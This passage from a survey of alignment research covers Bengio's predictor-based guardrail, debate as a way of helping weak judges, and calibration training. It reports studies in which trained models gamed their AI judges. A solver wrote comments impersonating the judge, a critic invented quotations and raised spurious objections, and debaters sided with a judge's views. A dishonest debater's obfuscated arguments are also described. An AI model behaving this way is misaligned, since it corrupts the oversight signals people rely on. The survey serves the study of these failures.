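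They also define consequence-invariance mathematically. If we relabel possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one example, published forecasts push a point left or right along a number line. A predictor that is unchanged by swapping left and right can't steer the point to +5 from both sides, because the swap would turn that target into −5. It could still steer the point to 0, which the swap leaves in place. The symmetry therefore rules out some goals but not others. Its exact relationship to the simpler rule about training signals is still an open question.

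Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses would show that R is large, but finding none wouldn't show that R is small. The theorem also measures danger using the posterior itself, so it can't detect a hazard that the training data doesn't reveal. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but says its argument depends on assumptions. The claim holds at most for hidden goals. The guardrail still makes the system less useful when it withholds an accurate answer, as in the toxin example.

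### Deciding what counts as a fact

Errors in contextualization could do lasting damage, because Bayes' rule gives probability 1 to anything recorded as a fact and no later evidence can lower it. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for sorting facts from communication acts but don't provide an algorithm. They suggest checking data quality and having the system abstain more often when records may be wrong.

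Their own examples show how hard it is to sort facts from other statements. They allow only measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, yet they include "The Earth orbits the Sun". LawZero includes "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both statements are true, but scientists inferred them from evidence. Someone applying the same loose standard in 1543 could have recorded "The Sun orbits the Earth" as a fact, and the Predictor could never have revised it.

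In his talk, Bengio treats even claims in scientific papers as communication acts. This is safer but leaves fewer facts to train on. It also leaves unclear how to treat measurements, since most reach a dataset through someone's report, and that person may have made them up.

### When the evidence runs out

Some claims, such as "Red is the best color," have no correct answer for the Predictor to find. They enter the data only as things a person said. Moral claims can enter the same way, and Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the system would discover moral truths.

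Other claims, such as those about what someone intended, are true or false but impossible to observe directly. For these, the Predictor should state an intermediate probability. Bengio's talk turns this into a question with a definite answer: whether the posterior probability lies between, say, 90% and 95%. But the posterior depends on the prior as well as the data, so if there is little evidence, two developers who chose different priors could build equally honest Predictors that disagree.

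Computing the exact posterior is also infeasible, so the Explainer would sample a small number of relevant hypotheses and the Predictor would average over them. The argument for accuracy depends on the assumption that training gets close to the posterior with enough computation, but it includes no estimate of how much computation that would take.

Bengio argues that, with enough data and computation, people could trust the system when it confidently labels a statement true or false. He concedes that an answer of "unknown" would be ambiguous, because the system might have computed the correct answer without outputting it. This ambiguity is acceptable for a guardrail, which can block any action unless the Predictor is confident that it is safe, but less acceptable for a doctor who needs an answer.

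Bengio told an audience member that the hardest part of the plan might be preventing latent variables from changing meaning. For example, "X is true" might come to mean "experts would say X". In subjects where the data contains only communication acts, both meanings could explain the data. If the meaning changed, the Predictor would imitate experts, including their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues expect measurements, translations and contradictions between statements to keep the meaning stable. They propose testing this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what someone said.

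### From predictor to agent

A long-standing objection is that anyone could turn such a predictor into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio says he now intends to build agents from the Predictor himself. He recognises that a clever agent might find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. If one harmful action in a thousand gets past the guardrail, an agent that considers 10,000 harmful actions will find about ten that do. He answers that the system would also estimate how reliable its own probabilities are and reject questions where they are unreliable. But the agent's search could also find actions for which those reliability estimates are wrong.

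*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that set out an earlier version of the proposal, claimed that the system would have no awareness of its own situation. A commenter doubted this, arguing that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself and that errors in its model of the world could act like persistent goals. In the 2026 version, the Predictor does model the effects of its own answers, so its safety no longer depends on that lack of awareness. Whether errors could act like goals still depends on the two unproven premises about R and C.

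Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that critics also expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. The design calls for training a new model instead of starting from an existing language model, which adds to the cost. Bengio admits that current methods are not certain to fail, but says that even a 1% chance of disaster justifies exploring alternatives.

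Neither the 2026 safety paper nor LawZero's accounts of the project report a trained prototype. Fornasiere and colleagues say that work is under way and that they plan to test each component at increasing scale. A fairly small experiment could test their prediction that flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat would mislead an ordinary model but not one trained on attributed statements. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a small language model on text that repeats a false claim many times, one copy with attribution and one without, and compare how much probability each assigns to the claim.

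## Using debate where there is no answer key

Without an answer key or a reliable source, a designer has to base the reward on the opinion of a judge, who may not be able to check the answer. Debate is a proposal to help such a judge by having a second model attack the answer. The judge decides after reading both sides.

### How the game works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. In later versions, if the judge gives the first debater's answer a probability of r, the first debater earns r and the second earns 1 − r, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Training makes the model more likely to make the kinds of statements that win. Since both debaters are the same model, each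 one's opponent improves along with it, which is called self-play.

In the hospital records from the earlier example, 60% of treated patients and 70% of untreated ones recovered. One debater cites these figures to argue that the drug harms patients. A judge who read nothing else would probably agree. The opponent replies that doctors gave the drug mainly to severe cases, and that treated patients did better than untreated ones among both mild and severe cases. The first debater answers that the drug itself may have made the cases severe. The opponent then quotes the admission forms, which record severity before the first dose. The dispute about causes now depends on when severity was recorded, which the judge can check. If the forms had recorded severity after treatment, the opponent would have lost at this point, so a debater who knew this would have had a reason to argue the other side.

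*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes debate's central assumption that telling the truth is easier for the model than lying. Suppose both debaters argue as well as they can, a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, and the judge sides with the truth in 70% of debates. A debater that can choose its side then earns an average of 0.7 for defending the true answer and 0.3 for defending the false one. If the judge sides with the truth in only 45% of debates, the same training teaches the model to argue for false answers. The designer can't tell from the rewards alone which of these is happening. The paper also asks whether the assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

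### What the theory promises

In theory, a judge can decide many more questions by hearing two opposing debaters than by reading a single argument. With limited time and one argument, a judge can settle questions whose answers have short proofs, a class that computer scientists call NP. Irving and colleagues argue that with perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class is probably much larger, and it includes the question of who can force a win in many board games. A proof that White can force a win would have to cover every reply Black might make. In a debate, one side plays White's moves, the other plays Black's, and the judge only has to see who wins that one game. If White can't force a win, a perfect opponent will find the replies that show it.

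An honest debater might need an infeasible amount of computation to defend a true answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed games in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount. The side arguing for the correct answer always has the higher expected reward, even if its opponent has exponentially more computation.

A dishonest debater can also make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which is so complicated that neither side can find its flaw. Suppose the debater supports a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. If the opponent can ask the judge to check only one step, it has a 0.1% chance of picking the flawed step, so the judge will almost always find that the challenged step is sound.

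In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the opponent no longer has to find the mistake in an argument. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover then has to show that the estimates are wrong. In the example, the estimator can give every step 99.9%, which leaves the whole argument with a 37% chance of being sound if errors are independent. The prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, so it can't improve much on 99.9% for any step. The guarantee requires a stability assumption, roughly that very small changes in these probabilities don't change the answer.

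In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) built what they describe as the first complete version of this game with language models and reinforcement learning. They used reasoning tasks over long texts, with checkable answers. They report that the incentives were misaligned even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

These guarantees assume that the judge is right about whatever it checks, so systematic errors by the judge are a separate problem. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting such errors, and suggest using a jury of varied judges that are less likely to share them. Friedl and colleagues' result about imitating a judge's predictable mistakes points to the same danger.

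### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them. The judge's accuracy was 88.9% with six pixels chosen by the debaters, compared with 59.4% with six random pixels.

Early experiments with language kept this advantage for the truth. The debaters had read a short story that the judge hadn't. Julian Michael explains in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long and that debaters could show the judge certified quotes. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. The assigned answer is correct half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time. Michael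 calls consultancy a stand-in for RLHF, where the judge also hears only one side.

Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one- and two-turn debates between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) ran longer debates between people, and their judges reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% under consultancy. In the same study, debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't help. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between models raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy further.

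Training the debaters proved harder. An early attempt, which Ansh Radhakrishnan described in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, didn't significantly raise judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to show a gain. Its judge, which couldn't see the story, became more accurate as the debaters trained to win. Training consultants to persuade the judge had no such benefit.

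In all of these experiments, the debaters could quote something the judge didn't have. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also gave judges mathematics, coding and logic problems that they could read in full. On these problems, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of debate's early success therefore came from finding evidence for the judge, which helps less when the judge already has all the evidence but can't tell what it implies.

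### Judges and debaters with beliefs of their own

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who already had opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them, to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Copies of GPT-4o with access to references argued in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

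| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. The paper's main result, that debate had a ten-point advantage, compares final accuracies. The consultancy sessions started almost two points lower, so the difference in improvement is closer to eight. Among sceptical judges, debate's lead was not statistically significant.

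Consultants were persuasive whichever side they took. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and judges who began with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. An opponent helped judges resist wrong arguments. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

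A debater can be said to believe the answers it gives consistently. If lying is harder than telling the truth, a model should argue more persuasively for what it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers. They asked four models each question several times in different wordings, and kept only the questions on which every model's answer stayed the same. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own answers. However, when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it gave higher ratings to the arguments against the model's belief.

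The result gives some support to the central assumption, but only if a lie means a statement the speaker believes to be false. A model that believed something false would have the same advantage in defending it, so the deferential model of 1543 might argue more persuasively against Copernicus than for him.

Carro and colleagues also let the models choose a side after reading a description of a judge designed to disagree with the models' views. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. A reward for persuasion would reinforce that choice whenever models win more often by agreeing with the judge than by trying to change the judge's mind.

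### Judges who lack the skill

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returns to problems that the judge can read in full. A strong model, the proposer, answers a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. This is a fairer test than one with an assigned consultant, because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it wouldn't give.

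They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column shows the change in points when they added a critic:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
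| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this. Those judges also checked much less of the reasoning after a critic had spoken, and tended to repeat the critic's objection as though it were evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge must be above a certain level of capability for debate to help.

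Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about the same share of correct answers. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong approvals the worse error because they teach the model that flawed answers are acceptable, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. With GRPO, though, a wrongly rejected answer gets a negative advantage whenever the judge approves another answer in the same group, which trains the model away from a correct answer.

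### Training against a fixed judge

A judge that is accurate at first may become less accurate as the model learns what the judge approves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts as the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The larger model acted as both solver and critic, using different prompts, and was trained in both roles throughout. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run with RLVR.

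| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The difference is only two points, and the researchers caution that their statistical test overstates its certainty because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

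The larger difference came after the peak. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver had learned to write comments as if it were the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. This would be valuable where no answer key exists, because nobody could measure accuracy to know when to stop training.

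Slower learning may explain some of this stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the same number of steps optimized the solver less against the judge. Slower learning alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic also learned bad habits. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It often objected to the wording of the problem, for example that the question didn't specify whether numbers had to be real. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless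 the designer restricts the players.

When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply raised its accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. In another test, they rewarded the critic using the answer key. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but made slow progress at persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

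Wells and colleagues (2026) had a similar setup and a more mixed result. Their solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge got worse. The solver can improve while the judge gets worse because its incentive depends on the difference between the judge's approval rates for correct and wrong solutions. Suppose the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge approves only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns six times as much reward on average, so the solver keeps improving even though the judge rejects most correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, which led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning to 768 tokens.

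It's unclear how much the critic needs to train. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, published an approximation of debate training that doesn't require a full training run. For each of 28 problems in programming, puzzles and formal proofs, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on programming and proofs, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, a critic that didn't train was no better than no critic. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts much less pressure on a judge than a full training run, so, as Arcadia Alignment suggest, a trained critic may matter only after the solver has learned to get past an untrained one.

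### Why people gained more than model judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave human and model judges the same debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over specific claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. Each of the 507 human participants took part in one session, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

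Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups started ten points apart. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group, so its final margin of less than eight points over 50% could plausibly be due to chance. The final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy is also inconclusive with groups this size. The experiment is better evidence that people revise mistaken answers after a debate than that debate makes them reliable judges.

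The results for several model judges, with no instruction to hold any particular belief, were as follows:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The contrast in the paper's title is about improvement rather than final accuracy, since every model here except Gemma was far more accurate after the debate than the human judges. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debates could add little new information but could still lead the models to abandon correct answers.

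The researchers also told model judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Among judges with the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The prompt asked judges to answer authentically from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may therefore have been playing its role, unlike a person who fails to change their mind. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, models playing people with similar beliefs did better than the people themselves, at 78.5% against 70.1%. Carro and colleagues suggest that their own instructions may have suppressed more of what the models knew than Rahman's did.

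Differences in what the judges lacked explain much of the remaining disagreement. Khan and colleagues' model judges hadn't read the story, so they started near chance and every honest quote was useful. Elasky and colleagues' judges had the whole problem, and gained only when the critic could assess it better than they could. Carro and colleagues' judges mostly knew the answer already. Their debaters had also never trained against the judge, whereas in Kenton and colleagues' runs debate helped mainly after training had begun to corrupt the judge's verdicts. Debate could therefore still be useful as a source of reward even if it adds nothing when the judge first sees it.

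### What debate does for calibration

Where the truth is known, we can score a judge's confidence in the same way as a model's. After the COVID-19 sessions, the judges' Brier score was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Accuracy accounts for 0.03 of this 0.10 difference, since judges who always stated their group's average accuracy as their confidence would have scored 0.21 after debate and 0.24 after consultancy. The rest comes from how well the judges' confidence matched whether their answers were right, so debate led to better confidence estimates as well as more accurate answers than consultancy.

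Both groups were still overconfident, especially above 80%, and the debate group would have scored better if everyone had stated 70%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Their high confidence helped identify which verdicts to trust, even though it overstated how often those verdicts were right.

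None of this makes the debaters calibrated. Suppose the evidence supports an answer with 70% probability. The debater defending it gets a reward of 0.70 if the judge ends at 70%, and 0.95 if the judge ends at 95%. Its opponent gets the most reward if the judge ends at zero. Neither gets extra reward for bringing the judge to 70%, so whether the judge ends there depends on how well their arguments balance and how well the judge weighs them. Band and colleagues' reward for hedged prose also depended on a reader's probability, but it scored the probability of the correct answer, on a log scale, which required an answer key.

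A designer could ask a debater to state its confidence, then score that number against the judge's verdict with a proper scoring rule. The debater would then do best by stating the probability that the judge will approve, which equals the probability of being right only if the judge makes no mistakes. If 60% of a debater's answers are correct but the judge approves 90% of its answers, a debater that stated 90% every time would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who had only the verdicts.

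### Discussion without a judge

Papers on factuality often use "debate" for a method with different incentives, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then take a majority vote. The models have no assigned sides or separate judge, and the method usually involves no training. Du and colleagues (2024) used it to improve factual accuracy. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that on reasoning problems it did no better than a majority vote over the same number of independent answers, which suggests that the benefit came from the extra samples rather than the exchange of views.

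Models that discuss a question can also persuade one another to give up a correct answer. Carro and colleagues let panels of model judges confer after watching a debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave up the correct answer 26% of the time when their assigned belief was true, but adopted it only 18% of the time when their assigned belief was false. Requiring these panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. But panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% by conferring. Among people, conferring did not improve accuracy, but a vote weighted by each judge's confidence reached 65%, the highest accuracy for any group of human judges.

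Developers can also train models to cooperate. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) rewards two agents for the same goal, a response that is safe but doesn't refuse a harmless request. Because they share a reward, neither agent gains by inventing objections, the way Kenton and colleagues' critic did. But if the reward comes from a judge who makes mistakes, both agents gain by exploiting those mistakes, whereas in a debate one agent gains by pointing them out.

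## Testing whether calibration carries over to new questions

A model's calibration depends on the questions it is asked, so it can fail when only the questions change. Suppose a model gets 90% of history questions and 70% of chemistry questions right, and states 80% confidence in every answer. On an even mix of the two, it is right 80% of the time and perfectly calibrated. If a chemistry teacher then asks it nine chemistry questions for every history question, it is right 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72% of the time. Its accuracy in each subject is the same as before, but its stated confidence of 80% is now too high.

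A model that stated 90% confidence on history questions and 70% on chemistry questions, matching its accuracy in each subject, would stay calibrated on any mix of the two. But training on the even mix does little to reward learning the difference. Stating the separate confidences would give an expected Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.16 for stating 80% every time, and the ECE on that mix would be zero either way.

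New questions can also be harder for the model than the training questions they resemble. If it gets only 40% of the teacher's questions right, even a confidence of 70% is far too high, and knowing the mix of subjects wouldn't help.

### Four kinds of new question

A transfer test scores a model on questions unlike those it trained on. The table gives examples for a model that trained on HotpotQA, where it answers questions from supplied paragraphs:

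| What is new | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemistry exam questions | The model misjudges how much chemistry it knows |
| Type of task | A mathematics problem with no source text | A cue that worked in training, such as a missing paragraph, no longer exists |
| Difficulty | Questions about obscure people | The model keeps stating the confidence that suited easier questions |
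| Time | An election after the training data ends | The model is used to recalling answers and has none to recall |

The designer must not use answers from the new questions to rescale the model's confidence or choose a prompt. The test also needs several sets of questions on which the model's accuracy differs, because a model that always states 90% looks well calibrated on any set where it is right 90% of the time. The Brier score of 0.25 for always stating 50% is a useful baseline, because a model that scores worse would improve its score by stating 50% every time.

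The main HotpotQA result for RLCR, the method that adds a Brier score to the correctness reward, already came from a different mix of questions than the model was trained on. In training, only a third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Damani and colleagues measured the ECE of 0.03 on ordinary HotpotQA questions, which all had both. Accuracy was 44% on the training mix and 62% on the ordinary questions, and the model's confidence rose with it. The model could adjust its confidence because it could largely tell the answerable questions from the others, with an AUROC of 0.80 on the training mix, whereas the model in the chemistry example had not learned to make that distinction.

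### RLCR on unfamiliar subjects

Damani and colleagues then tested the same models on six sets of questions that involved other subjects and other types of task. The last three columns are averages over the six:

| | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on new sets | Brier score on new sets | AUROC on new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
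| RLVR with separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR did better than every alternative, and its average accuracy of 56% was slightly higher than RLVR's 54%. It was the only method here with a Brier score better than 0.25, which is the score for always stating 50% confidence. But its ECE was seven times as high as on HotpotQA.

The AUROC hardly fell, from 0.69 on HotpotQA to 0.68. So the model could still rank its answers about as well as before, and what failed to carry over was the overall level of its confidence. The results for each set show how:

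| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |

ECE was lowest on TriviaQA, where accuracy was close to the model's 62% on HotpotQA, and tended to rise as accuracy moved away from 62% in either direction. The model must have been overconfident on SimpleQA, where accuracy was too low for underconfidence to produce an ECE that large, and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was too high for overconfidence to do so. If all the errors on each set ran in that direction, average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only about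 15 percentage points, compared with 79 for accuracy.

A model with these accuracies that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have an average ECE of 0.24, barely worse than RLCR's 0.21. Its Brier score would be 0.25, against 0.21 for RLCR. On new subjects, RLCR therefore helps mostly by ranking answers. A developer could rescale that ranking into calibrated probabilities, but only with checked answers from the new subject.

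Testing on only one new dataset could have made almost any method look best. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.00 on CommonsenseQA, where its usual high confidence happened to match its accuracy of 89%. Damani and colleagues also trained a version of the separate classifier using the Brier score. It had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA and 0.63 on GSM8K, which suggests that it gave low confidence to most unfamiliar answers, whether or not they were right.

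### After training on mathematics

Models trained on mathematics were less well calibrated on other datasets. RLCR's average ECE was 0.10 in mathematics but 0.25 across five other datasets. On those five, RLVR averaged 0.49, and the better of the two separate classifiers averaged 0.27, close to RLCR. The RLCR model's Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50% confidence. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.54.

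RLCR's calibration carried over better when the model first learned from 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis. That version had an ECE of 0.18 on the five sets, but its accuracy there was 44%, compared with 51% for plain RLCR. Damani and colleagues read its responses and found that it often worked out the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently a habit from mathematics. When they added a line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there for questions unrelated to mathematics, accuracy rose to 50% and ECE to 0.21. A fall in accuracy on new questions can therefore come from the answer format as well as from lost knowledge, and reading some responses can help distinguish the two.

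*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports no such cost.

In experiments published in 2026, researchers trained models on mathematics with RLCR and four other methods for rewarding confidence. An initial round of supervised fine-tuning for calibration improved calibration, discrimination and accuracy for all five methods.

### Other models and other methods

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other small models. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE on the six new sets was 0.20 under RLCR and 0.48 under RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.17 under RLCR and 0.29 under RLVR. Qwen3-8B's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23, so that model was better calibrated on the new sets than on HotpotQA. RLCR's advantage over RLVR is therefore more consistent across models than the gap between familiar and new questions.

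*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the reward compares this estimate with the share of correct answers in the GRPO group. After answering, it states its confidence in that answer, and the reward compares this with whether the answer was right. After training on mathematics, CALIBER had the lowest ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA among the methods compared, including rewards modelled on RLCR's. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, it was only competitive. RLCR also did worst on obscure facts, probably because training on mathematics problems or supplied paragraphs doesn't teach a model how often it misremembers such facts.

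It's less clear why rewarding confidence during reinforcement learning should transfer better than a separate classifier. Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty in text, its confidence has to keep adjusting as its accuracy improves, and one network both solves the problem and judges the solution. They tested only the first, and found that leaving out the written reasoning raised RLCR's ECE on the new sets from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than the classifier's 0.24.

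*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) casts doubt on the third reason. It describes a separate calibrator that learns from the main model's answers at successive stages of that model's training. After training on mathematics, this calibrator carried over to factual questions better than methods that train confidence by reinforcement learning, and better than a calibrator that learned only from the finished model. A shared network therefore doesn't seem necessary. Learning from answers at several levels of skill may matter more, which fits the second reason.

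Variety in the training questions seems to help for a similar reason. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a calibrator on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks that require an AI assistant to use tools. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the same kind of calibrator trained on GAIA. A calibrator trained on one type of task transferred best to tasks that required similar thinking.

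*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a system trained to read confidence from a model's internal activations. The system carried over between sets of questions that needed similar reasoning, but its gains were inconsistent between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a case where transfer failed completely. A model learned to use software tools through standard distillation, which trains a model on guidance from a teacher, and its calibration collapsed on chemistry questions. The paper reports that calibration held up when the confidence levels used in training were based on how often the model's own attempts succeeded.

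In these experiments, calibration carried over better to questions similar to those in training, and similarity in the kind of reasoning mattered at least as much as similarity in subject. The training on causal puzzles described earlier had the same limit. These experiments don't show how well calibration carries over in the largest models, whose makers train them on a far wider range of tasks.

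### Forecasting events that haven't happened

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers in its pretraining text, even if the benchmark is new to the researchers. Forecasting questions avoid this problem if the events happen after the training data ends. Unlike most benchmarks, they also provide a strong human comparison, either a crowd's estimate or a market price.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and once the outcome was known, it received the negative Brier score as its reward. They later added 100,000 questions that a program had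 generated from the news.

When researchers test a forecaster on past events, information about the outcomes can leak into the test in unexpected ways. Suppose they collect resolved questions in June and find "Will the minister resign by December?" among them. The question could have resolved by June only if the minister had resigned, so its presence reveals the answer. Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only test questions that were due to close before they collected the data. They also used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove questions whose headlines contained later information, and dated every test forecast after the last training question had resolved.

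These were the results on 1,265 test questions:

| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
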